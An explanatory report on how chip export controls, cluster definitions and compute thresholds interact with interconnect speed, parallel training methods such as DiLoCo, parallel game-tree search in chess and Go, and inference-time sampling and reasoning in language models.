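In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The main control applied to a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and communication. The communication limit was 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, counting links to other chips but not to ordinary working memory, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains. The arithmetic limit was 4,800, measured as the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's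 A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second.

A second, lighter control covered chips that reached either of two lower limits, a processing performance of 8 trillion operations per second or links of 150 gigabytes per second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*.

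The same rule defined a supercomputer without mentioning how its chips were connected. KPMG reports that the definition covered a system capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a hall 17 metres square and 4 metres high. The volume limit stood in for connection, since processors packed into one hall are probably working together.

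The main control applied only to chips that met thresholds for both arithmetic and link speed, so a chip could escape it by falling short on either. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Exchanging the same data takes one and a half times as long as on the A100. The slower links slow training only while the chips are waiting for data, and engineers can often arrange for chips to calculate and communicate at the same time.

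The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old limits with simpler ones. An arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, of 4,800 or more is enough by itself for a chip to be covered. Below that, coverage also depends on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reports one of the lower bands as a score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92. It also quotes the government's explanation that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The A800 has the same score as the A100, 4,992, so the new rule covered it regardless of the speed of its links.

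The density test also prevents a buyer from replacing one large controlled chip with several small ones that add up to the same speed. Officials therefore switched from measuring how well a chip communicates to measuring how much arithmetic capacity its maker packed into it, which is easier to check.

### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

The executive order of October 2023, by contrast, required a minimum link speed. Its threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and it applied only to machines in a single data centre, connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster needs about 100,000 chips to reach the threshold if each can perform 10^15 operations per second.

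Network engineers count in bits and chip makers usually count in bytes, which are eight times as large. The order's 100 gigabits are 12.5 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of the 600 gigabytes in the 2022 chip rule. The chip rule's figure applied mainly to the very fast links that join a small group of chips, often eight, inside one machine, while the order's figure applied to the slower network between machines.

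The order set a minimum link speed, then counted the theoretical maximum performance of the connected chips. Under CTP, the thousandth processor would have added less to the total than the second, but the order counted all 100,000 chips in full. This made the rule easy to apply. The link-speed condition also excluded large collections of machines in one building with only slow connections, such as those that serve websites. How well it identified machines suitable for training depended on what data chips need to exchange during training.

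### What chips must send each other

In data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange gradients once per update. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers also divide the model itself, which they can do in three ways.

Tensor parallelism divides the work inside each layer. A layer multiplies its input by a large table of parameters, and each chip holds a piece of the table. Many of the results are sums of contributions from several chips, so the chips must add their partial results before the next layer can start. They do this throughout the model, both when making a prediction and when calculating the gradient.

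Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. A group sends its output to the next group and receives gradients back, much as workers pass parts along an assembly line. There is little to send, but a group has nothing to do until work reaches it. Developers therefore cut the batch into small pieces, called microbatches, and feed them in one after another. With p groups and m microbatches, the share of time that each group stands idle is:

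Idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight groups and an undivided batch, each group is idle 87.5% of the time. Splitting the batch into eight microbatches reduces this to 47%, and splitting it into 64 reduces it to 10%. Very small microbatches are inefficient, however, because each chip has to read its parameters from memory again for every one. Newer schedules fill the idle time by postponing calculations that no other group is waiting for. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe one that removes the idle time entirely if p groups have at least 2p − 1 microbatches, or 15 for eight groups.

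Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. It places different experts (the interchangeable parts of a layer) on different chips and sends each token's data to the chip with the right expert. If a token uses several experts at once, the chips must also combine the results, which takes more communication.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give formulas for the traffic. The table below applies them to a model with 100 blocks of layers and about 120 billion parameters, trained on 4.2 million tokens per update. Each method divides the work eight ways. The last row assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same width and depth that sends each token to one expert per block.

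| Method | What it divides | Numbers sent per update |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch | 1.7 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | the calculations within each layer | 144 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism | the sequence of layers | 0.7 trillion |
| Expert parallelism | the experts | 8.9 trillion |

Tensor parallelism sends 200 times as much data as pipeline parallelism here, so developers usually keep it within a small group of chips with the fastest links. The other methods can use the slower network between machines. A single bandwidth figure for a whole cluster is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a model, because performance depends on whether the developer can match each kind of traffic to links that can carry it.

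The best mixture of parallelism methods changes with cluster size. Tensor parallelism creates a lot of traffic at first, but this traffic grows only with the square root of the number of chips when engineers cut the tables in both directions. In a simplified case where only total traffic matters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a cluster 16 times as large should use twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many tensor slices.

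### How large a run the links allow

Each method divides the work into smaller pieces as chips are added, and small pieces slow down even a single chip. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to use each number it fetches many times, which requires tables of roughly 900 rows and columns. With smaller tables, it waits for its own memory as well as for other chips.

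Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month training run among chips. For H100 chips and a model that uses all its parameters for every token, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 operations. The older, slower A100 has a higher limit of 3 × 10^28. Between the two generations, Nvidia roughly tripled the arithmetic speed of an eight-chip machine but only doubled the speed of its connection to other machines.

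Above that limit, each added chip still increases the work done per second, but by less and less. When bandwidth is the constraint, utilisation typically falls with the third or fourth root of the number of chips. Under the fourth-root rule, using 16 times as many chips halves utilisation, so together they do eight times as much work per second.

Latency limits the size of a training run that must finish in a fixed time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including the delay in sending the result. A model with 100 blocks needs 400 such steps in a row for one update, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work. About 2.2 billion updates fit into three months. At 4 million tokens each, the model sees 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with 4.3 ×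 10^14 parameters. Training that model takes about 2 × 10^31 operations, and a larger run could not finish in three months.

Both limits are sensitive to the assumptions. In the simplified formulas, they rise with the square of the batch size and the square of the training time, and fall with the square of the number of blocks. A six-month run could therefore be four times as large as a three-month one. The simulation gives these results for the point at which utilisation starts to drop:

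| Assumption | Limit in operations |
|---|---|
| H100 chips with standard links | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| The fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| The fastest links and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10^31 |
| Standard links, with batches that grow as DeepSeek estimated | 3 × 10^33 |

Better links or shorter delays alone raise the limit 5 to 20 times, but together they raise it 2,500 times. Larger batches help more than either, if the critical batch size grows fast enough to make them worthwhile.

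Developers have already moved toward larger batches. Kimi K2's batch of 67 million tokens is about 17 times the 4 million that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed in their formulas. Other things being equal, that would raise the limits almost 300-fold. Such large batches probably waste some operations, though, so a developer that uses them to raise the limits may also end up with a higher operation count.

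The model also leaves out chip failures and assumes that work is spread evenly among experts. Both simplifications make the limits look higher than they are. Cost is likely to limit training first, since a run of 10^30 operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. At the much smaller sizes that laws now address, a well-built cluster can train a model without losing much efficiency to the connections between its chips.

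### Training with less communication

Data parallelism normally requires an exchange after every update. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which makes these exchanges rare. Several copies of a model start with the same parameters and train separately on different data for many updates. The system then averages the changes in the copies' parameters, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends the new parameters back to every copy for the next round. In the original experiments, eight copies that merged every 500 updates performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

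Those models were small, and copies trained separately might drift further apart in larger ones. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google tested this in 2025 by fitting scaling laws to DiLoCo. They found that its results were predictable and that, with good tuning, it improved faster with model size than ordinary data parallelism. It also worked best with larger batches. A later version, Decoupled DiLoCo (2026), no longer makes all the copies merge at once, so a slow or broken group of chips does not hold up the others.

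Real projects have been much smaller than frontier training runs. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time calculating, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States. By the standard formula, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the European threshold. In 2026 a group of participants trained Covenant-72B over the internet with a related method. Its 72 billion parameters and roughly 1.1 trillion tokens imply about 5 × 10^23 operations, or about 5% of the threshold.

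DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of a model. The much heavier traffic of tensor parallelism remains within each copy, so a developer of a very large model still needs groups of closely connected chips. The scaling results also may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Still, they weaken the assumption behind the executive order's cluster definition, which was that useful training happens in one building on one fast network.

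### Cluster speed and total operations

A cluster's useful speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, which is affected by the connections between its chips. Suppose two clusters each have a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, but one runs at 40% utilisation and the other, with poorer connections, at 20%. The first reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days and the second in 58. A rule based on peak speed alone would treat them as equal, so a regulator that wants to know what an owner could train in the next month has good reason to ask how the chips are connected.

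Any minimum link speed in a compute rule will go out of date. CTP treated all links of 20 megabytes per second or faster alike, and the chip limit of 600 gigabytes per second lasted a year. Rules about individual clusters may also miss training that is spread over several sites, whereas a limit on total operations applies wherever the chips are.

A count of training operations does not need to be adjusted for how the chips are connected. If a developer performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a poorly connected cluster and a regulator applied CTP's 35% rating for 1,024 processors, the result would be 4.2 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. The regulator would then miss a model as capable as one trained with the same number of operations on a better-connected cluster. The discount makes sense for a machine's speed because idle processors do less work in a given time. A training total already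 excludes idle time, so the discount would subtract it twice.

Connections between chips can still change the total number of operations indirectly. A developer with slow connections may choose larger batches or less frequent merging, and may then need more operations to reach the same loss. An ordinary count includes these extra operations without any information about the network. The extra operations make a false positive slightly more likely.

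## What parallel search in chess and Go achieved

Chess and Go programs choose a move by examining many possible continuations, and their builders have split this search across many processors for decades. The search runs while a finished program plays, so it uses inference compute (the operations needed each time someone runs a program or model), which a count of training operations leaves out. Game programs also have ratings, so researchers can measure how much strength extra processors add.

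### Game trees and alpha-beta pruning

A game tree starts from the current position and branches at every legal move, then at every reply, and so on. A chess program follows the branches to some depth, scores the positions it reaches, and assumes that the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. Higher scores are better for the program.

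| Move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The opponent would answer A with reply 1, so A is worth 5. Reply 1 to B leads to a score of 3, so B is worth 3 at most and the program can drop it without looking at the other two replies. Reply 1 to C scores 6, so the program has to check reply 2, which scores 4 and rules C out. The program plays A after examining six positions instead of nine. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move.

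The saving from alpha-beta pruning grows quickly with search depth. A search four moves deep, with 36 legal moves in each position, has about 1.7 million final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only 2,591 of them. Lecture notes from MIT (2018) describe this as taking the square root of the work, or searching twice as deep for the same work.

### Why pruning resists parallel work

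The program could drop B after one reply only because it had already finished A. If three processors start together on one move each, the processors working on B and C have no score for A to compare with, so each examines all three replies. The program could instead put all three processors on A's replies, then give B and C one processor each and leave the third idle.

| Method | Time steps | Positions examined | Idle processor-steps |
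|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Three processors, one for each move | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Three processors, all on A first | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Both parallel methods have a speedup of 2 and an efficiency of 67%. Starting all the moves at once requires 50% more operations, while finishing A first leaves processors idle for part of the time but adds no operations. Real programs also lose time sending scores and new assignments between processors.

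MIT calls the usual remedy "Young Siblings Wait". The program searches the first move in a position alone. If that move does not justify skipping the rest, the program searches the others in parallel and aborts any search that turns out to be unnecessary. This works because, at each position in a well-ordered tree, either a single move is enough to justify skipping the rest or the program has to search every move anyway.

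In the early 1990s a program that used this method reached a speedup of 126 on 256 processors, an efficiency of 49%. The processors were idle about 17% of the time, and extra search and communication took roughly another 34% of their capacity. *Distributed game-tree searching* also attributes the limited success of earlier parallel programs to waiting and extra search. The program it describes reduced waiting by reassigning idle processors to help busy ones.

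### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. Its designers reported its parallel efficiency separately for tactical positions, which contain long sequences of forced moves, and for quiet ones. They measured this efficiency on a version with 24 chips, but had only indirect evidence for the full machine.

| Chips | Tactical positions | Quiet positions |
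|---|---|---|
| 24 | speedup 7, efficiency about 30% | speedup 18, efficiency 75% |
| 480 | efficiency about 8% | efficiency about 12% |

The last row implies speedups of about 38 in tactical positions and 58 in quiet ones. Twenty times as many chips therefore made the search only about five times faster in tactical positions and three times faster in quiet ones. Forced sequences are hard to divide among chips because each move depends on the one before, and a few lines of play can take far longer to search than the others.

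Most of the loss on the full machine was probably idle time. Each chip could examine at least 2 million positions per second, or about a billion for all 480, but Deep Blue averaged about 100 million in tactical positions and 200 million in quiet ones. The designers knew that the parallel search could be better, but chose to use their limited time to improve how the machine judged positions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

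Alpha-beta search worked poorly in Go because there are about 250 legal moves per position and positions are hard to score. From 2006 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing simulated games from it. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik, 2008) describes a cycle of four steps. The program follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't stored, adds that position to the tree, plays a quick game from there to the end, and updates the average result of every position it passed through. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

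The simulated games don't depend on each other, so they suit parallel processors. Choosing where to start them is harder to share, because each choice should take account of earlier results. Chaslot and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work:

- In leaf parallelization, one processor picks a position and all of them play games from it. They must wait for the longest game, and if the first eight of 16 games are losses, the other eight probably add little.
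- In root parallelization, each processor builds its own tree, and the program adds up the results at the end.
- In tree parallelization, all processors work on one shared tree. They may all follow the same promising line, so the program can record a temporary "virtual loss" in every position a processor passes through. This makes the line look worse to the other processors until the real result arrives.

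They tested these methods in their program Mango, on a 13×13 board with one second per move, against a fixed opponent. They measured the increase in simulated games per second and the "strength-speedup", which is how many times longer a single processor would need to play equally well. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of games the parallel program played for each game a single processor would have needed.

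| Method, with 16 processors | Increase in games per second | Strength-speedup | Games played per game needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 7.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Shared tree, without virtual loss | 8.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Shared tree, with virtual loss | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| Root | 16 | 14.9 | 1.1 |

Virtual loss hardly changed the number of games per second but removed most of the redundant ones. The root method did best, with an efficiency of 93%, although the margin of error in its win rate means the strength-speedup could be from about 12 to 18. With four processors, its strength-speedup was 6.5, more than the number of processors. Chaslot and colleagues suggest that a single long search tended to get stuck on one mediocre line, while four separate searches were less likely to all make the same mistake. The root method's advantage disappeared on a 9×9 board, where it and the shared-tree method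 won about equally often with four processors.

Later results for virtual loss were mixed. *An Analysis of Virtual Loss in Parallel MCTS* applied tree search to a physics problem and found that virtual loss still made the search worse. *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) replaced virtual loss with a count of the simulations still in progress and reported a linear speedup on Atari games and a commercial benchmark.

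The open-source Go program Fuego, searching a shared tree on an idealised machine with no communication delays, scaled almost perfectly to at least 64 processor threads with virtual loss, but only to eight without it. Thousands of threads would still have been of little use at tournament time limits, because each doubling of Fuego's search time added less strength than the one before. The trend pointed to a ceiling well below expert play, which more processors could only help the program reach sooner.

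Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues found something similar in another Go program, MoGo. Its parallel versions were efficient and did well against other copies of MoGo, but in some situations more time per move did not help. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, the program Zen, running on one four-core machine, beat Fuego running on 80 cores and MoGo running on 640.

### AlphaGo's hardware comparison

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates the winner from a position. The search used both, along with quick simulated games.

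AlphaGo's networks reduced the amount of search it needed. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of many simulated games played with a strong policy network, but took 15,000 times less computation. In its match against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on a single machine and on a distributed system, in which one computer stored the tree and remote processors played the simulated games and ran the networks. Both versions used virtual loss. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games.

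| Version | Ordinary processors (CPUs) | Graphics chips (GPUs) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

The distributed version had 22 times as many GPUs, or 4.46 doublings. It gained 250 points, which is about 56 points per doubling of GPUs, or 54 per doubling of CPUs. It also won 77% of its games against the single machine, which implies a lead of 210 points, or 47 per doubling of GPUs. Given the margin of error in that result, the gain could be between 33 and 59 points per doubling.

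The gains behind these averages varied widely. With 40 search threads, going from one GPU to two added 557 points, from two to four added 112, and from four to eight added 40. Going from 176 GPUs to 280 added only 28. The way the program used its chips could matter more than their number. On the single machine with eight GPUs, raising the number of search threads from one to 40 added 687 points without any new hardware, probably because one thread could not keep the chips busy.

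*ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that doubling the number of simulations per move added about 200 rating points to a later Go program, even after full training. If AlphaGo gained as much from each doubling, its extra 250 points were equivalent to only 2.4 times as much search, an efficiency of about 11% on 22 times the GPUs. This estimate is rough because the programs differ and ratings from games between versions of one program can exaggerate a gain.

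The single-machine and distributed versions used the same trained networks, so their training compute was identical. A law that counted only training compute would treat them alike, even though the distributed version won three out of four games against the single-machine version. Using search at all made a much larger difference than distributing it across machines. AlphaGo's policy network had a rating of 1,517 without search. With search and simulated games, but still without the value network, the program reached 2,416.

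### How much training a search can replace

AlphaGo's results don't show how much extra training would have matched the gain from more search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a two-player game where each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns only from games against itself. He saved copies during training and tested them with different amounts of search.

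On a 9×9 board, a network with a tenth as much training as another needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well, and one with a hundredth as much would need about 225 times as much if the pattern continued. More training could not reduce the search below a single position. Each network's gains from extra search also levelled off eventually.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement in play, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. He was surprised that compute for one could replace compute for the other at such a similar rate.

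Increasing search by a factor of 15 to reduce training can still lower total compute, because a single search is tiny compared with a training run. Jones's fitted formula puts the training needed for perfect play on a 9×9 board at about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. Cutting that by nine-tenths would save about 1.5 × 10^16. A suitable network needs about 500,000 operations to examine a position, so increasing the search from 32 positions to 480 would add about 2.2 × 10^8 operations per move. The extra search would cancel out the saving only after roughly 65 million moves. A company that serves many users might therefore prefer more training, while someone who needs only a few very good answers could use much less compute by training less and searching more.

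At the same exchange rate, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 if it used 15 times as much search. The European threshold would cover only the second model. If their shared capability was dangerous, the first would be a false negative.

The factor of 15 may not apply directly to language models. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 operations, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold, and he warned that the smooth pattern might be specific to Hex and its simple rules. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found regular scaling in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, but cautions that this may not hold for Go, chess or shogi, which have larger boards and more possible moves.

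Board games also give search unusual advantages. A program can list every legal move, simulate its consequences exactly, and determine who has won at the end. A language model asked for a business plan has no comparable way to score a finished answer. Code and mathematical proofs are closer to games, because software can test or check them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to parallel search is parallel sampling, running the model many times on one problem and choosing among the answers. Its value depends heavily on whether anyone can recognise the best answer.

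## What parallel computing adds when a language model is used

In parallel sampling, every attempt at a problem uses the same trained parameters, so the extra operations don't count as training compute. A model's status under a compute threshold is therefore the same whether a user asks it once or 10,000 times. The number of dangerous models a threshold misses for this reason depends on how much better the answer chosen from many attempts is than the answer from a single attempt.

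### What repeated attempts can find

A model picks each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem usually differ. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
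| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The next 100 add 23 percentage points, and the 100 after that add less than 9.

Idle chips do not cause these diminishing returns. The attempts exchange no data, so 100 copies of a model finish in about the time the slowest one takes, and parallel efficiency is close to 1. Running attempts together can even reduce the chip time each one needs, because a chip that has fetched the model's parameters from memory can use them for many attempts at once.

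However, parallel sampling uses extra operations. A single copy making attempts in order can stop at the first success, if something can recognise it. With p at 1% and a limit of 100 attempts, it makes 63 attempts on average, while 100 copies started together make all 100 unless someone stops them early. With p at 10%, the single copy needs about 10 attempts, so the parallel run does about ten times the work to get an answer sooner.

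In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming tasks. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

| Model and task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixing software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
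| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time fixed 43% of the same bugs in one attempt. Luck probably explains part of the result in the last row, since many competition problems have short numerical answers that a model can guess correctly. Sampling also can't bring out an ability the model lacks. The Pythia models did not solve any programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

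Coverage of a whole set of problems rises more slowly than the formula suggests for any single problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to a small number of very hard problems. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time on half the problems in a test and 0.1% of the time on the other half. Coverage is 5% with one attempt, 33% with ten, 55% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. The easy half is solved by about 100 attempts, so later gains come from the hard half. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes from the same pattern that once the easy problems run out, each new success often takes exponentially more computing, so developers have to put more of it into individual answers.

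The spread of difficulty also makes results at high budgets partly predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of single-attempt success rates and used it to predict how coverage would grow with more attempts. On simulated data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute than the usual method for the same accuracy. An evaluator could roughly estimate what 10,000 attempts would achieve without running that many.

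### Choosing among the answers

Coverage is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the formula's result depends almost entirely on two assumptions, that attempts are independent and that selection is perfect. Perfect selection is sometimes possible. A proof checker can identify the one valid proof among 10,000 bad ones, and a good set of tests is nearly as reliable for computer code.

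Without a checker, the usual method is to take a vote and return the most common answer. Brown and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the best method for picking an answer without a checker, whether by voting or with a reward model, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

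A vote selects the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts would almost never be right. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the same vote would almost always be right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proved that as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

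A test of this used 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% after about 64 attempts and hardly changed after that, although at least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems. The vote levelled off because the model kept returning to a small number of answers, typically about thirteen per problem by a measure that gives rare answers little weight. Influence between attempts was not the cause, since the success rate on a given problem barely changed from one session to the next.

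A test from October 2026 with newer models shows how much a simple check can help in choosing among several programs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 contest problems, which makes 500 sets of three. In 457 sets, at least one program was correct. Running the programs on the few examples printed with each problem identified a correct one in 453 sets. When the model judged its own programs instead, it submitted a correct one in 376 sets. Most of that gap came from judging stages that returned no usable choice, and submitting the first program in those cases raised the figure to 437. In mathematics, where the problems came with no such examples, judging and voting did about equally well.

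Yang and colleagues also tested whether extra inference let a cheap model match a strong one. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the five models, with at most four times the budget of a single answer.

| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra inference | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mathematics problems | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| 100 programming problems | 99 | 99 | 93 |
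| 160 tasks in everyday apps | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| 30 tasks at a computer's command line | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Opus also solved 99 of the programming problems once a missing software library was available. In mathematics, sampling closed about half the gap, but Flash then cost $0.176 per problem at full price, compared with $0.103 for Opus. Sampling closed almost none of the gap in the app tasks, where actions can't be undone and the models had to compare plans and carry out just one.

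This is some reassurance for supporters of a training count, because a modest amount of sampling did not turn a weak model into a strong one. A 2024 result was less reassuring. Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2, given five attempts per bug, fixed 29.6% of a set of bugs for $10.80, while GPT-4o fixed 24% in single attempts for $39. But the benchmark's own tests identified the correct fixes. A programmer with a new bug, or someone who wants a model's help with a weapon, may not have such tests.

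### One long chain or many short ones

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token depends on the ones before it. Someone with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long chain or on many short attempts. The total work may be the same, but the long chain has a far greater span. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a chain of 160,000 tokens takes about 27 minutes, while eight parallel chains of 20,000 tokens take a little over three minutes.

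*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that for many important problems, the short chains can't replace the long one. It uses Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each entry depends on others, so more people would not help. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

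The formal definition counts a problem as parallel if a circuit can solve it with depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size and width that grows no faster than a power of the size. Depth is the circuit's span, and width is how much it computes at each step. Any other problem is inherently serial. The Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it allows only a fixed number of dependent steps. Writing out a chain of reasoning allows more, because the model makes another pass for every token and can build on what it has already written.

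In principle, enough guesses can replace serial steps, but the number needed rises exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 80% of the time. With 10 steps in a row, an attempt succeeds about 11% of the time, so a dozen attempts will probably include a success. With 50 steps, about 1 attempt in 70,000 succeeds. A model that checks each step and corrects its mistakes before going on would avoid most of those extra attempts.

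The theory has gaps, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that some problems computers can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns worst cases. Even if a problem is inherently serial, most of the examples people meet in practice may be easy to divide, and a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough.

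In most experiments, one long chain of reasoning does better than several shorter attempts that use the same number of tokens in total. Liu and colleagues cite results from four sets of mathematics problems in which longer reasoning beat voting among shorter attempts. These comparisons somewhat understate the benefit of parallel computing, since voting often discards a right answer that one of the attempts has found. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a similar comparison in competitive programming. A single attempt of about 60,000 tokens solved 34% of the problems. With 160,000 tokens, repeatedly checking and refining one answer solved about 49%, while generating answers in parallel solved about 45%. The best results came from combining the two methods, with 16 rounds of checking in each of up to 16 parallel threads. This used up to 7.6 million tokens,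 and results kept improving after those from refinement alone had levelled off.

Other experiments found that longer chains can reduce accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prompted mid-sized models to keep thinking when they were about to answer. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and using the same number of tokens to generate several chains and take a vote worked better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared different chains by the same model on the same question. On mathematics tests, the shortest chain was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. The longest was right less often, by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all tests.

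The second result is weaker evidence against the serial hypothesis than it seems, because a model may write more after it has already made a mistake, in which case the length did not cause the failure. The first result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns models that were told to keep thinking, which is different from training a model to use a long chain well. Most likely, a problem needs a minimum number of serial steps, and steps beyond that minimum help less than a fresh attempt.

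### Parallel streams inside one model

Parallel computing can also be used to produce each token. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) run several slightly altered versions of the same input through one model at the same time, using the same parameters for each. A small added component then combines the outputs into a single prediction. The model learns both the alterations and how much weight to give each output.

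They trained models of up to 4.4 billion parameters with one to eight streams. In their fitted formula, a model with N parameters and P streams performs like an ordinary model of this size:

Equivalent parameters = N × (1 + c × ln P)

The constant c was 0.39 for computer code and 0.33 for general text. Eight streams therefore act like 1.8 times as many parameters for code and 1.7 times as many for text. The gain on code-writing tests was somewhat larger. A model with 1.6 billion parameters and eight streams scored 39.1%, about the same as one with 4.4 billion parameters and a single stream.

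Running eight parallel streams takes about eight times as many operations as running one, while using a model 1.8 times as large for a similar improvement takes only 1.8 times as many. But the streams need less additional memory and time. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues estimate that eight streams add 1/22 as much memory use and 1/6 as much delay as enlarging the model to get the same improvement. The added delay is small because a chip serving a single user spends most of its time fetching parameters, so the extra streams use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle.

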